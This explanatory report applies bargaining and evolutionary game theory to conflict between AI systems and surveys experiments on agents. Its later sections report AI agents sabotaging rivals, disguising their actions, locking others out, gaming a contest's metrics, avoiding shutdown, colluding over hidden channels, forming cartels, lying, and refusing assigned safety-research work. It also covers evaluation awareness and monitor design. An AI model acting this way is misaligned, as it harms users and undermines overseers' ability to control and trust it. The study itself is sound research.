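The agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation suggests a less dangerous commitment, in which each side binds itself to fight only if its rival rejects a particular split. That split should give both sides more than they expect from the original game. In one equilibrium of the example, each side demands 70 with probability two thirds and expects to get about 37, so any split that gives both more than that, such as 50–50, would be better. But this solves the problem only if both sides pick the same split. If they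 use different standards of fairness, they may again bind themselves to incompatible demands.

Clifton proposes adding layers of commitments. If the first demands clash, the systems move to a second bargaining procedure, and if that fails, to a third. Each layer gives them another chance to avoid a fight, but this works only if their procedures are compatible in at least one layer. A side might also demand more in the first round because it expects a second.

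### Replacing the fight with something cheaper

The two sides can also reduce the damage by changing what happens when their demands clash. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, an arrangement that leaves every side at least as well off as it would have been otherwise, however the bargaining would have gone. The two sides can adopt one without knowing how likely they were to fight or agreeing on a fair division.

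Suppose A and B agree that if both demand 70, they will each take 30 units and leave the other 40 unused. A fight would leave each with 20. If the agreement doesn't change their demands, each gains 10 whenever they would have fought and loses nothing otherwise.

But the less destructive substitute also changes what each side wants to demand. Against a rival that demands 70, A now gets 30 whether it demands 50 or 70. Against a rival that demands 50, A still gets 20 more by demanding 70. Demanding 70 no longer carries any risk, so both sides will do it and get 30 each. That is less than the 37 they expected in the equilibrium with real fights, and much less than the 50 they would get if both planned to demand 50.

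The arrangement is therefore safe only if both sides also bind themselves to demand no more than they would have if the fight were real. In the equilibrium where each side demands 70 two thirds of the time, they would have fought in four cases out of nine. Saving each side 10 in those cases raises its expected payoff from about 37 to 41. But either side could raise its own expected payoff to about 43 by secretly demanding 70 every time. Inspection therefore has to cover how a system chooses its demands as well as whether it will accept the substitute.

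A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. B adopts an extra goal, such as preventing A from running a pointless simulation of clouds, which is Clifton's example. B treats a threat to run the simulation exactly as it would treat a threat to destroy 30 units of capacity, and is equally likely to give in. If running the simulation takes A slightly fewer resources than destroying the capacity, A will threaten to run the simulation instead. If B then refuses, A runs it, which does no harm to B's original goal.

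A must lose almost as much by carrying out the harmless threat as by carrying out a threat against the capacity, or B will attract more threats. If A loses 4 instead of 5, threatening becomes worthwhile when B's chance of giving in is above 29 per cent instead of 33. B must also really care about the clouds. If A suspects that B will refuse to give in because it knows the threat is harmless, A will go back to threatening the capacity.

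*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) proposes ways to make language-model agents respond to surrogate threats as they would to real ones. If training also changed how an agent responded to real threats, the agent might do worse against a rival that ignored the surrogate. Unlike refusing all threats, adopting a surrogate goal doesn't harm the other side, so a rival has less reason to resist it. It also doesn't require anyone to work out which side is in the stronger position.

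Even if the surrogate goal is believable, the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda notes that B might later protect it with another surrogate, and then protect that one in turn. Since each new goal must be easier for A to threaten than the last, B could end up giving away much more than it would with a single surrogate. Miller and colleagues describe a related decoy, in which a system that wants paperclips makes itself hate green ones. Enemies who want to hurt it will then make green paperclips, which serves its original goal.

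### Why the two sides may not reach an equilibrium

The 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* combines these ideas in one framework. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them. Each program can respond to what the other would do. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. If one program is bound to demand 50 per cent and the other 70, and neither program gives way, each side does what it had said it would do if bargaining failed, which may be to fight.

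Before the programs bargain, each agent can commit to part of its program, wait while it learns or thinks more, or decide whether to receive news of the other's commitments. If Bob gains from making a high demand only when Alice hears about it and gives way, she can remove his reason to make it by showing that she will refuse news of his commitments. But Bob can do the same to her, and then both have to choose without knowing what the other has done.

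The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information about its strength or willingness to fight. It doesn't assume that the agents reach a program equilibrium, in which each program is the best response to the one the other side actually chose. Alice and Bob may have to commit before they know each other's choices, and their guesses may be wrong. The post treats this as one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining but leaves the full argument for later.

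The equilibrium assumption matters in the demand game. With it, either one side gives way or the two fight in four cases out of nine. Without it, two sides will always fight if each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other will make a high demand, and will always split evenly if each puts that chance at 80 per cent. Dropping the assumption makes the model more realistic for systems that have never met, but the model then can't predict much without an account of how the systems form their beliefs.

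Copies of the same model may have an advantage here. If A and B are sure to make the same choice, the only possible results are 50 each and 20 each, so both should demand 50. Barasz and colleagues trace this argument to the 1960s and note that the writer Douglas Hofstadter called it "superrationality". It is controversial whether the fact that A and B reason alike is enough to justify demanding 50, because A's choice doesn't cause B's. The argument also fails if different instructions lead the copies to different choices.

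A reader of the post suggested that two sides with clashing demands could avoid an all-out fight by each destroying a little of the other's share, in proportion to how far its own share fell short of its demand. If each insisted on 51 per cent, both could end up with 47 per cent. The reader added that each side must also punish the other for the punishment it receives. Otherwise a side could demand 70 per cent at no risk, hoping its rival would ask for only 30.

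## What if the systems learn or are selected instead of calculating?

Real AI systems get much of their behaviour from training, which makes an action more likely after it has scored well. Developers also keep only the versions that perform best. So far, A and B have worked out their best strategies, but neither training nor selection requires a system to do this. Game theory can still apply, because its logic requires agents to have a strategy but not to be consciously rational, as *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) points out.

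### Hawks and Doves

Animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. In many snake species, for example, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) argued that this restraint benefits the individual animal, in addition to helping the species survive, which was the accepted explanation.

The best-known version of their idea is the Hawk-Dove game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002). A Hawk attacks until it is injured or its rival backs down. A Dove shares the prize with another Dove but retreats from a Hawk. Suppose the prize is worth 40 and an injury costs 100. When two Hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other is injured, so each has an expected payoff of (40 − 100) / 2 = −30.

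| Average payoff | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 |

These payoffs have the same order as in Chicken, but each animal inherits its strategy instead of choosing it, and strategies with higher payoffs leave more offspring. A Hawk among Doves gets 40 while the Doves get 20, so Hawks spread when they are rare. Doves also spread when they are rare, because a Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks get −30. If h is the share of Hawks, a Hawk averages 40 − 70h and a Dove 20 − 20h. These are equal when h is 0.4, and selection pushes the population back to that point from either side. In general, the share of Hawks settles at the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, provided the loss is larger.

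The usual model of this process is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. According to *Modelling cultural evolution*, the equation also roughly describes the combined behaviour of many agents that learn from rewards while interacting with each other.

With 40 per cent Hawks, 16 per cent of meetings are fights. The average payoff is 12, compared with 20 in a population of only Doves.

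The 16 per cent is an average across the population, so it may not be the chance that A and B will fight. If 40 per cent of systems always attack, two of them will fight every time they meet, and two of the others never will. If every system instead attacks 40 per cent of the time, any pair has a 16 per cent chance of a fight. The overall rate of fighting is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which kind of population A and B belong to. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) studies populations that can contain pure Hawks, pure Doves and individuals that randomise.

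The calculation also assumes that both sides come from the same population. Suppose two developers each train a line of systems, and systems from one line meet only systems from the other. If slightly more than 40 per cent of the first line are Hawks, Doves do better than Hawks in the second. As the second line's Hawks become rarer, Hawks do better in the first. Eventually the first line is all Hawks and the second all Doves, so they never fight. Something similar can happen between two individual learners. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two neural networks learned to avoid colliding with each other. They started from symmetric positions, but one ended up with more of the burden of avoidance.

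### When selection favours total war

The 1973 paper used a more detailed model, with five strategies and 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing. Animals took turns, and on each turn an animal could use a harmless tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat. Each use of a dangerous tactic had a 10 per cent chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning was worth 60 and a serious injury −100, and an animal that retreated unhurt lost nothing.

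Hawks could not take over this population. Against Hawks, another Hawk averaged −19.5, while a "Mouse", which always ran from danger, averaged 19.5. The most stable strategy was "Retaliator", which used dangerous tactics only in reply to them. In a population of Retaliators, no other strategy did better, though Mouse did equally well.

Maynard Smith and Price describe two changes that would make Hawk the winning strategy. One is to raise the chance of injury from a single dangerous act to 90 per cent, which favours whoever strikes first. The other is to make retreat as bad for the animal as injury, as it would be if the animal fought only once in its life. The same conditions, a large first-strike advantage and permanent defeat, also lead calculating systems to attack.

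### Agents that learned to remove a rival

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) tested whether learning alone could produce aggression. The study, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, placed two agents in a simple video game called Gathering. An agent got 1 point for each apple it collected, and the apple grew back after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent for a set time. Hitting a rival earned no points, so the only benefit was the chance to collect apples alone.

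Each agent was a small neural network that learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. The researchers measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both agents were in the game. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were very plentiful, an agent couldn't collect them all even by itself, so it gained nothing by removing its rival. System A, which calculates instead of learning, likewise has less reason to attack if it needs only 50 units of capacity.

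Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive, except when apples were very plentiful. Firing takes time now and brings rewards later, much as A loses something now by striking B but gains capacity in later rounds.

Larger networks were more aggressive too. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more by catching prey together. Cooperation was the harder skill in that game, and larger networks cooperated more. Greater ability therefore lets agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was too difficult before, whether that is aggression or cooperation.

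The researchers then paired aggressive and peaceful agents to estimate the payoffs of each combination. When the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had no time alone with them.

These networks had two layers of 32 units each, tiny by present standards, and each treated its rival as part of the environment. Newer agents can adapt to a rival during a game. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained such agents against a wide variety of partners. An agent that adapts can be extorted, because its rival can teach it to give way. When both agents could extort each other, the pressure led them to cooperate.

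The training method also matters. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small language model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a method called Advantage Alignment. The resulting agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated, but attacked one that always attacked.

Learning can also do damage when agents are only competing for a shared resource. In Johnson's (2026) study of such populations of AI agents, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, both reinforcement learning and a greater variety of models made dangerous overload of the system more likely when the resource was scarce, although the risk fell when agents formed groups.

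### Programs bred to destroy each other

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share one simulated computer, and the last one running wins. A warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including a rival's code. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly alter existing warriors, and kept those that scored best.

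They first bred one warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Of those programs, 283 lost to or drew with at least one of the new warriors. But the average warrior beat or drew with only about 28 per cent of them, because each had specialised in beating one opponent.

The researchers then bred a series of warriors, each against the earlier champions in its series. Later warriors did better against human programs they had never met. Separate series also became more alike in behaviour, though not in code. Sometimes three champions beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so none was best. Training against a long history of champions produced 77 per cent fewer such circles than training against only the latest one.

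The most successful warriors tended to split into many processes. A rival has to stop every process to eliminate such a warrior, just as A would have to find every copy of B to eliminate B.

The experiment can't show whether programs would choose to destroy each other, because the scoring rule requires it. Surviving warriors share a fixed number of points at every moment. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one kills the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 and its victim 0.5. The total is 2 as long as one of them survives, so the contest is zero-sum and there is nothing to gain from a truce.

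### How relative scores select for spite

A system can come to treat its rival's losses as gains even when the contest is not zero-sum. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what other agents want. The Gathering agents need not be spiteful, because they gained apples by removing a rival.

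Spite could arise if developers reward agents for beating each other. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which a player can occasionally remove 100 points from its opponent's score, unnoticed and without gaining any itself. The player has no reason to do this if prizes depend on points, but it does if they depend on rank, and it may even give up a few of its own points to do so. With only two participants, ranking makes the contest fully zero-sum.

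Selection on relative results changes the Hawk-Dove game too. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz in which a strategy's success is its own payoff minus s times its opponent's, where s is the degree of spite, from 0 to 1. At s = 0.25, the share of Hawks in the example rises from 40 to 67 per cent. Above about 0.43, Doves die out, although Hawks then average −30 in the original payoffs. A Dove still loses nothing by retreating from a Hawk, but the Hawk's gain of 40 now counts against it.

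The same formula shows what spite does to the bargaining range between A and B. If both have the same degree of spite, the range shrinks:

| Degree of spite | A's share in a deal | Largest first-strike advantage that allows peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 70 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 54 to 66 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 57 to 63 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 60 only | 0 |

In the last row, each side values the other's loss as much as its own gain, so it cares only about its lead over the other and the contest is zero-sum. A 60–40 split gives A a lead of 20, and so does a fight on average (50 − 30). Any other split leaves one side worse off than fighting would. Even at 60–40, neither side expects to lose anything by fighting, so the slightest first-strike advantage is enough to make both attack. Clifton notes that even weaker spite makes the other causes of conflict more dangerous, because fewer outcomes leave both sides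 better off than fighting would.

Spite can help a side in bargaining if only that side is spiteful and the other knows it. If A's degree of spite is 1 and B's is 0, the lowest offer A will accept rises from 50 to 60, while B will still concede up to 70. Macé and colleagues list this bargaining advantage as one way that training could select for spite. They also warn that a less spiteful AI may get worse deals, though they expect the effect to be small.

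The pressure towards spite weakens in larger groups, where harming one rival does little for an agent's rank. Suppose a developer scores each of eleven systems by its lead over the average of the other ten. A's opponent then counts for only a tenth of that average, so the degree of spite is 0.1 and the bargaining range is about 52 to 68. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) found that under strong selection spite became less common as the population grew. But Oesterheld notes that if only two systems have a realistic chance of coming first and they can recognise each other, their meetings are still effectively zero-sum.

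His remedy is to divide the participants into two groups. Each system plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing from an opponent's loss. But each system then faces about half as many opponents, which makes the results less reliable. Selection on long-run payoffs may even favour concern for others. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues found in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) that purely selfish learning rules were unstable in most of the classic two-player repeated games.

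A relative score in training doesn't necessarily produce a spiteful goal. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes drones that were rewarded for racing well against a rival and learned to block it. After the rival crashed, a drone flew more cautiously, averaging 5.3 metres per second instead of 5.9. The blocking therefore looks more like a way to win than a wish to harm. Macé and colleagues say it is very unclear how training environments shape an AI system's goals when its developers have failed to control those goals.

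### Which results need perfect rationality?

Selection and calculation often lead to the same result. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly everyone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every such strategy is also a Nash equilibrium. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, systems that hold back always do worse than those that attack, so selection removes them even if no system reasons about the game.

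Selection and calculation also lead to the same result in the war of attrition. Maynard Smith and Price found that members of a stable population must differ in how long they will continue, and they derived the distribution of those times. With a prize worth 100 and losses of 10 an hour, each side quits at a rate of 0.1 an hour under that distribution, exactly as in Levin's equilibrium between calculating players.

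The Stag Hunt's threshold of one half also remains, but it applies to the actual share of attackers instead of each side's beliefs. If more than half the population attacks, restraint dies out. A credible announcement of peaceful intentions can stop two calculating systems from fighting, but it has no effect on systems that have never learned to respond to one. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) explains that learners who switch only to strategies with higher payoffs can't leave an equilibrium where any player who changes strategy alone does worse. Mutual attack in the Stag Hunt is such an equilibrium. Learners who sometimes switch to strategies with lower payoffs can escape it.

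Retaliation is easier to explain without perfect rationality. A calculating B has no reason to retaliate once the damage is done, whereas a Retaliator retaliates by habit. But while nobody attacks, Mice do as well as Retaliators, so the number of Mice can drift upwards. Once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population in the 1973 model, a strategy that occasionally tests its opponents with a dangerous act does better than Retaliator. Excessive retaliation can also survive training. Macé and colleagues point out that if the threat of endless punishment keeps every training run peaceful, no agent carries out the threat, so training never corrects the excess.

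Results that rely on long chains of reasoning are the least secure. Backward induction implies that two systems that know which round is last will fight from the first. Yet the language models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other in games of fixed length. The unravelling of hidden information is similarly doubtful, because it requires A to infer from B's silence what each type of B would have disclosed.

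The bargaining range follows from the payoffs, so it exists whether or not the systems calculate. But a deal inside it requires a way to make and accept offers, which the agents in Gathering didn't have. They also learned from thousands of encounters in which a removed rival always came back. Two systems in a real conflict might get only one encounter, and a system eliminated in it can't learn from the result. Both systems would enter it with habits from training, where eliminating a rival may have carried little penalty and lasted only a short time.

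## What do AI agents do when given incompatible tasks on shared machines?

The fight between a Rust agent and a Go agent over one server comes from an experiment that Anthropic published on 13 August 2026. Each run lasted four hours and used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine ran a service written in Python. The researchers told one copy to move the service to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, without telling any of them about the others. They did 120 runs with each model. The blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the agents also had administrator rights, so any of them could shut out the rest.

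With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals', using increasingly aggressive software that could copy itself. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing ones, and disguised what they were doing. One agent running Claude Opus 4.6 planned to pass off its Rust service as the TypeScript one, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

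These agents actually disabled software, whereas a language model in a crisis simulation only announces an attack. Still, they mostly fought over access to the fourth machine. An agent that lost its account there could no longer do its task, but it was not eliminated, because it kept running on its own machine.

### How the fights ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one refused to continue. It ended in a truce if all three agreed to stand down or settle the matter another way. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

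| Model | How its runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Most by force or not at all |
| Opus 4.6 | Most by force or not at all |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, some by a truce that followed a lockout |
| Mythos 5 | 98 per cent in a truce, some of them after a lockout |

About 118 of Mythos 5's 120 runs (98 per cent) ended in a truce. In some of these, one agent won by locking the others out, then later restored their access and made peace. Anthropic says that Mythos models often locked out their rivals before finding a better solution, and that they are not strictly better than other models at breaking out of a conflict. The final outcomes therefore understate how much force Mythos 5 used.

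In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They apologised in the notes attached to code changes, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent that had hidden one of its programs wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity."

### Right about the damage, wrong about the motive

The agents were right that someone kept undoing their work, but wrong to think that this was the other agents' purpose. There is nothing to negotiate with a saboteur that wants only to obstruct, but an agent with a conflicting order might accept a second server or let its user decide.

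Many of these agents stopped once they understood the motive, as they might in a Stag Hunt but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This doesn't prove they were in a Stag Hunt, since they may not have had consistent payoffs at all.

Anthropic blames the long fights between the older models on their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. Another possible cause, based on the war of attrition, is that the agents lost very little by fighting. The owner loses computer time and service, but an agent may not count those losses. In the earlier example, where two sides fight over 100 units and each loses 10 an hour, about 55 per cent of fights end within four hours. That falls to about 8 per cent if each side counts an hour of fighting as a loss of only 1.

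These explanations suggest different remedies. If the agents misunderstood each other, telling them about the conflicting orders at the start should shorten the fights. If they didn't count the losses, they would also need a reason to avoid them, such as a limit on their computer time.

### Why would a winner give the server back?

Administrator rights created a large first-strike advantage. Suppose two evenly matched agents are competing for 100 units, a fight costs each of them 10, and whichever locks the other out first is certain to win. Attacking first is then worth 90 to either agent. No division of the 100 units can give both that much, so the theory predicts that each will try to lock out the other as soon as it can.

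The runs that ended by force fit this prediction. A Mythos Preview agent considering a lockout reasoned like a system that would prefer peace but doesn't expect to get it. It called the lockout "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but thought the alternative might be an endless war that made the server unusable.

Game theory does not predict the reversed lockouts, at least if an agent cares only about its task. An agent that has shut out both rivals has the whole server, worth 100. Giving that up for a one-in-three chance of winning a fair contest reduces its expected payoff to 33. The agent benefits from this trade only if it counts keeping the others locked out as a loss of more than 67, or thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that a human will take the server away from it.

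The agents may have acted out of concern for others, or because they expected a human to check what they had done. Anthropic trains its models to have values beyond completing the task, and the reference to "real colleagues" suggests that the agents gave some weight to harm to others. The two explanations predict different behaviour where no human is likely to look, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

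### A contest in place of a fight

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the service performed in each language and to let the agent whose version did better keep the codebase. This settled the conflict without further damage, as a simulated war would.

The contest was not neutral, however, because the Rust agent expected Rust to win on speed and looked for measures that would favour Rust without appearing unfair. It wrote in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

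Suppose winning is worth 100 to each of the three agents, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning a fight but loses 10 by fighting. A fight is then worth about 23 to each, so an agent that cares only about its task should accept a contest instead of a fight only if it has at least a 23 per cent chance of winning the contest. If the Go and TypeScript agents each need that chance, the Rust agent's chance can be no higher than about 53 per cent. If the Rust agent was almost sure to win, the other two either misjudged their chances when they accepted the contest or wanted something besides completing their tasks.

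The agents' behaviour afterwards supports the same conclusion. Powell's objection to settling a dispute by drawing lots is that the loser has nothing and can still go back to fighting. The losing agents were in that position, but they conceded. Anthropic calls the contest a "commitment device" but describes nothing that bound the losers to it.

Agents can avoid fighting more simply when they can divide what they share. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes that often conflicted, and abandoned most of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview clashed far less often, mainly because each kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. The three agents in the server experiment could not divide the work this way because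 each had orders to convert the whole service.

### Peace for the agents, failure for two users

When the Go and TypeScript agents conceded, they dropped their users' instructions. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* therefore argues that the agents succeeded in making a truce but failed to do what their users had delegated to them. Better communication helps users only if the agents' agreement still gives users what they wanted.

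The service could move to only one language, so at least two users were bound to be disappointed. The problem with the contest was that the agents chose which ones. The users might have cared more about maintenance than speed, or preferred to keep the Python version. In some truces, the agents stopped and asked a human, which left that choice with people. Counting these together with the other truces hides the difference that matters most to users.

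The post recommends rules that the agents can't renegotiate, such as a requirement to stop when instructions conflict and a check on the result by someone outside the group. It also recommends withholding administrator rights, which would limit the damage and reduce the first-strike advantage, because an agent that can't lock out its rivals has less to gain by moving first. A coordinator with real control could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before work began. Simply telling an agent that it is in charge may achieve little, since naming one agent chief executive made little difference in Anthropic's game experiment.

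### What the experiment can't establish

The researchers built the conflict into the tasks, so the results show what agents do once in conflict, not how often conflicts arise. Anthropic does not describe any specific case of the real behaviour that inspired the experiment. It published the results in a blog post, without a full paper or the code others would need to repeat the work.

All the agents were Claude models, and each run used copies of the same one. Agents from different developers might find it harder to guess each other's motives, or might be less willing to forgive. With three agents, two can also combine against the third, which can't happen between A and B.

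The agents also had no orders to exploit a truce. A harder test would include a rival that apologised, waited for the others to remove their defences and then locked them out. In a separate experiment, Anthropic measured how well a model made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied, without warning the model that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Older models might therefore be easily fooled by a false offer of peace.

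The agents may also have behaved better because they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model shows significant awareness of being evaluated and does not always mention it in its written reasoning. The card also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions break the rules. A model may therefore commit sabotage even when it recognises that sabotage is wrong.

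### When copies make the same choice

Copies of one model often act alike, which changes the odds of a fight. In the equilibrium of Chicken where each side chooses at random, both attack one time in a hundred if they choose independently. If A and B are copies that always make the same choice, both attack one time in ten, and each side's average loss rises from 0.1 to 1.

Anthropic found that agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all settled on the same strategy and attacked at the same time, even though they could talk to each other. This sharply reduced their rewards. The agents were copies, and by the superrationality argument, copies that are sure to choose alike should hold back. Each may have expected to be the only one to attack. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agents knew which round was last. If they did, backward induction could also explain the result.

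Agents can make the same choice even when they have a vast number of options. In one early run of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their working copy of the code the same name. Agents can also flood a shared system with requests without being hostile. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all tried to get ahead by sending requests constantly. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

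Similarity can also prevent a fight. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents with no direct communication still matched each other's public prices to the penny. In both cases, the rivals held back from competing at their customers' expense.

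Copies are therefore more likely to attack together or hold back together, and less likely to split, with one attacking and the other yielding. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. The copies in the server experiment also had different orders, and some gave up while another kept fighting.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that large groups of agents could suddenly turn dangerous because their behaviour is correlated, even if none had a lasting hostile goal. Something in a shared environment might affect all of them at once, or an idea might spread from one to the next. He recommends that monitoring systems run on different models from the agents, ideally from a different family, so that monitors and agents don't fail at the same time.

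### Incidents that nobody designed

An accidental case is closer to the elimination argument than the server experiment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026) that Anthropic had set several Mythos 5 agents to solve mathematics problems and unintentionally had them share files, tools and a limited number of requests to outside software. Agents shut down others that were using the same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report but, according to 凤凰网, didn't explain how the agents did it. Anthropic classed the behaviour as destructive action in pursuit of a goal that people had set.

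Unlike the Rust and Go agents, these agents had compatible goals, since one could solve its problem without preventing another from solving a different one. They competed only for the means to solve their problems, as in the elimination argument. They could have divided the request allowance, so there was probably a bargaining range. They attacked the rival programs themselves instead of just those programs' access to a server. Whether this amounted to elimination depends on whether anyone restarted the programs.

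The same model, Mythos 5, made peace in 98 per cent of the server runs, so a model's behaviour in one setting may not reliably predict its behaviour in another. The agents on the server had four hours and could leave each other explanations. The mathematics agents may have had less time or no obvious way to communicate, but the published account is too brief to tell.

Agents can also obstruct a task without attacking anyone. In another case that 凤凰网 describes, researchers told a group of agents to find training data that could cause misbehaviour and that human reviewers would probably miss. After three days, a supervisor noticed the work was going slowly. One agent had written in the group's shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others had then refused to continue as well. People may approve of this refusal, but a note urging sabotage might spread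 the same way.

In other recent incidents, agents helped each other when they should have worked separately. During their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board and shared methods of attack. Anderson reports that some agents justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were already taking part. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse cyberattacks, so the incident doesn't show how its ordinary products behave. The UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Mythos 5 had also coordinated between separate test runs, using public code repositories.

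Training may help determine whether agents fight or collude. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to take direction from other agents. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run rival vending-machine businesses, Claude models lied, threatened competitors, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

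## How do language models behave in simulated wars?

Simulated wars are less realistic than the fights on Anthropic's server, but researchers can more easily change one rule at a time in them, much as game theorists do in their models.

In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, often suddenly, and that in rare cases their arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

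### A game that ends with the first attack

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, by Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford, describes a very simple simulated war. In each round, two copies of a model choose simultaneously whether to attack, and the game ends after the first round in which either does. The prompt doesn't include the number of rounds. It gives no numerical payoffs, but ranks the outcomes in the same order as the Prisoner's Dilemma, from best to worst: attacking while the rival holds back, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and holding back while the rival attacks.

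Chupilkin ran this game 20 times with each of four models, then changed one feature at a time by adding a third player, telling the agents there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting them send messages. All versions stopped after ten rounds, whether or not the agents knew it. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in war.

| Model | Basic game | Three players | Known last round | Messages |
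|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All 80 games | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Knowing which round was last led many agents to attack, as backward induction predicts, and some wrote out that argument before attacking. In theory both sides attack in round one, but 20 of the 80 games lasted longer, and in 28 only one side attacked. Not every language model attacks when it knows the last round, since the small model trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated in games of fixed length.

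Adding a third player made war more common, as one would expect when each agent has to trust two others instead of one. Part of the increase comes simply from having another agent that could attack. GPT-5 Mini kept the peace in 25 per cent of its two-player games, as it would if each copy independently held back half the time. Three such copies would keep the peace in 12.5 per cent of games, but GPT-5 Mini did so in only 5 per cent. Sonnet never attacked in two-player games but went to war in 30 per cent of its three-player games, so the third player also changed the agents' choices.

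The 65 per cent in the basic game is hard to compare with theory, because a ranking of outcomes is not enough to produce a prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report, mutual restraint is worth −1 a round and attacking a peaceful rival is worth 0. If nothing counts after the game ends, attacking is always better, since it stops the losses. Adding 4 to every payoff keeps the same ranking, but peace is now worth 3 a round and a successful attack is worth 4 once. Against a rival that keeps holding back, peace is now better if the chance of another round is above one in four. GPT-5 typically wrote about avoiding the worst outcome and Sonnet about the value of many peaceful rounds, and both readings fit the prompt.

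### Why the early attacks matter

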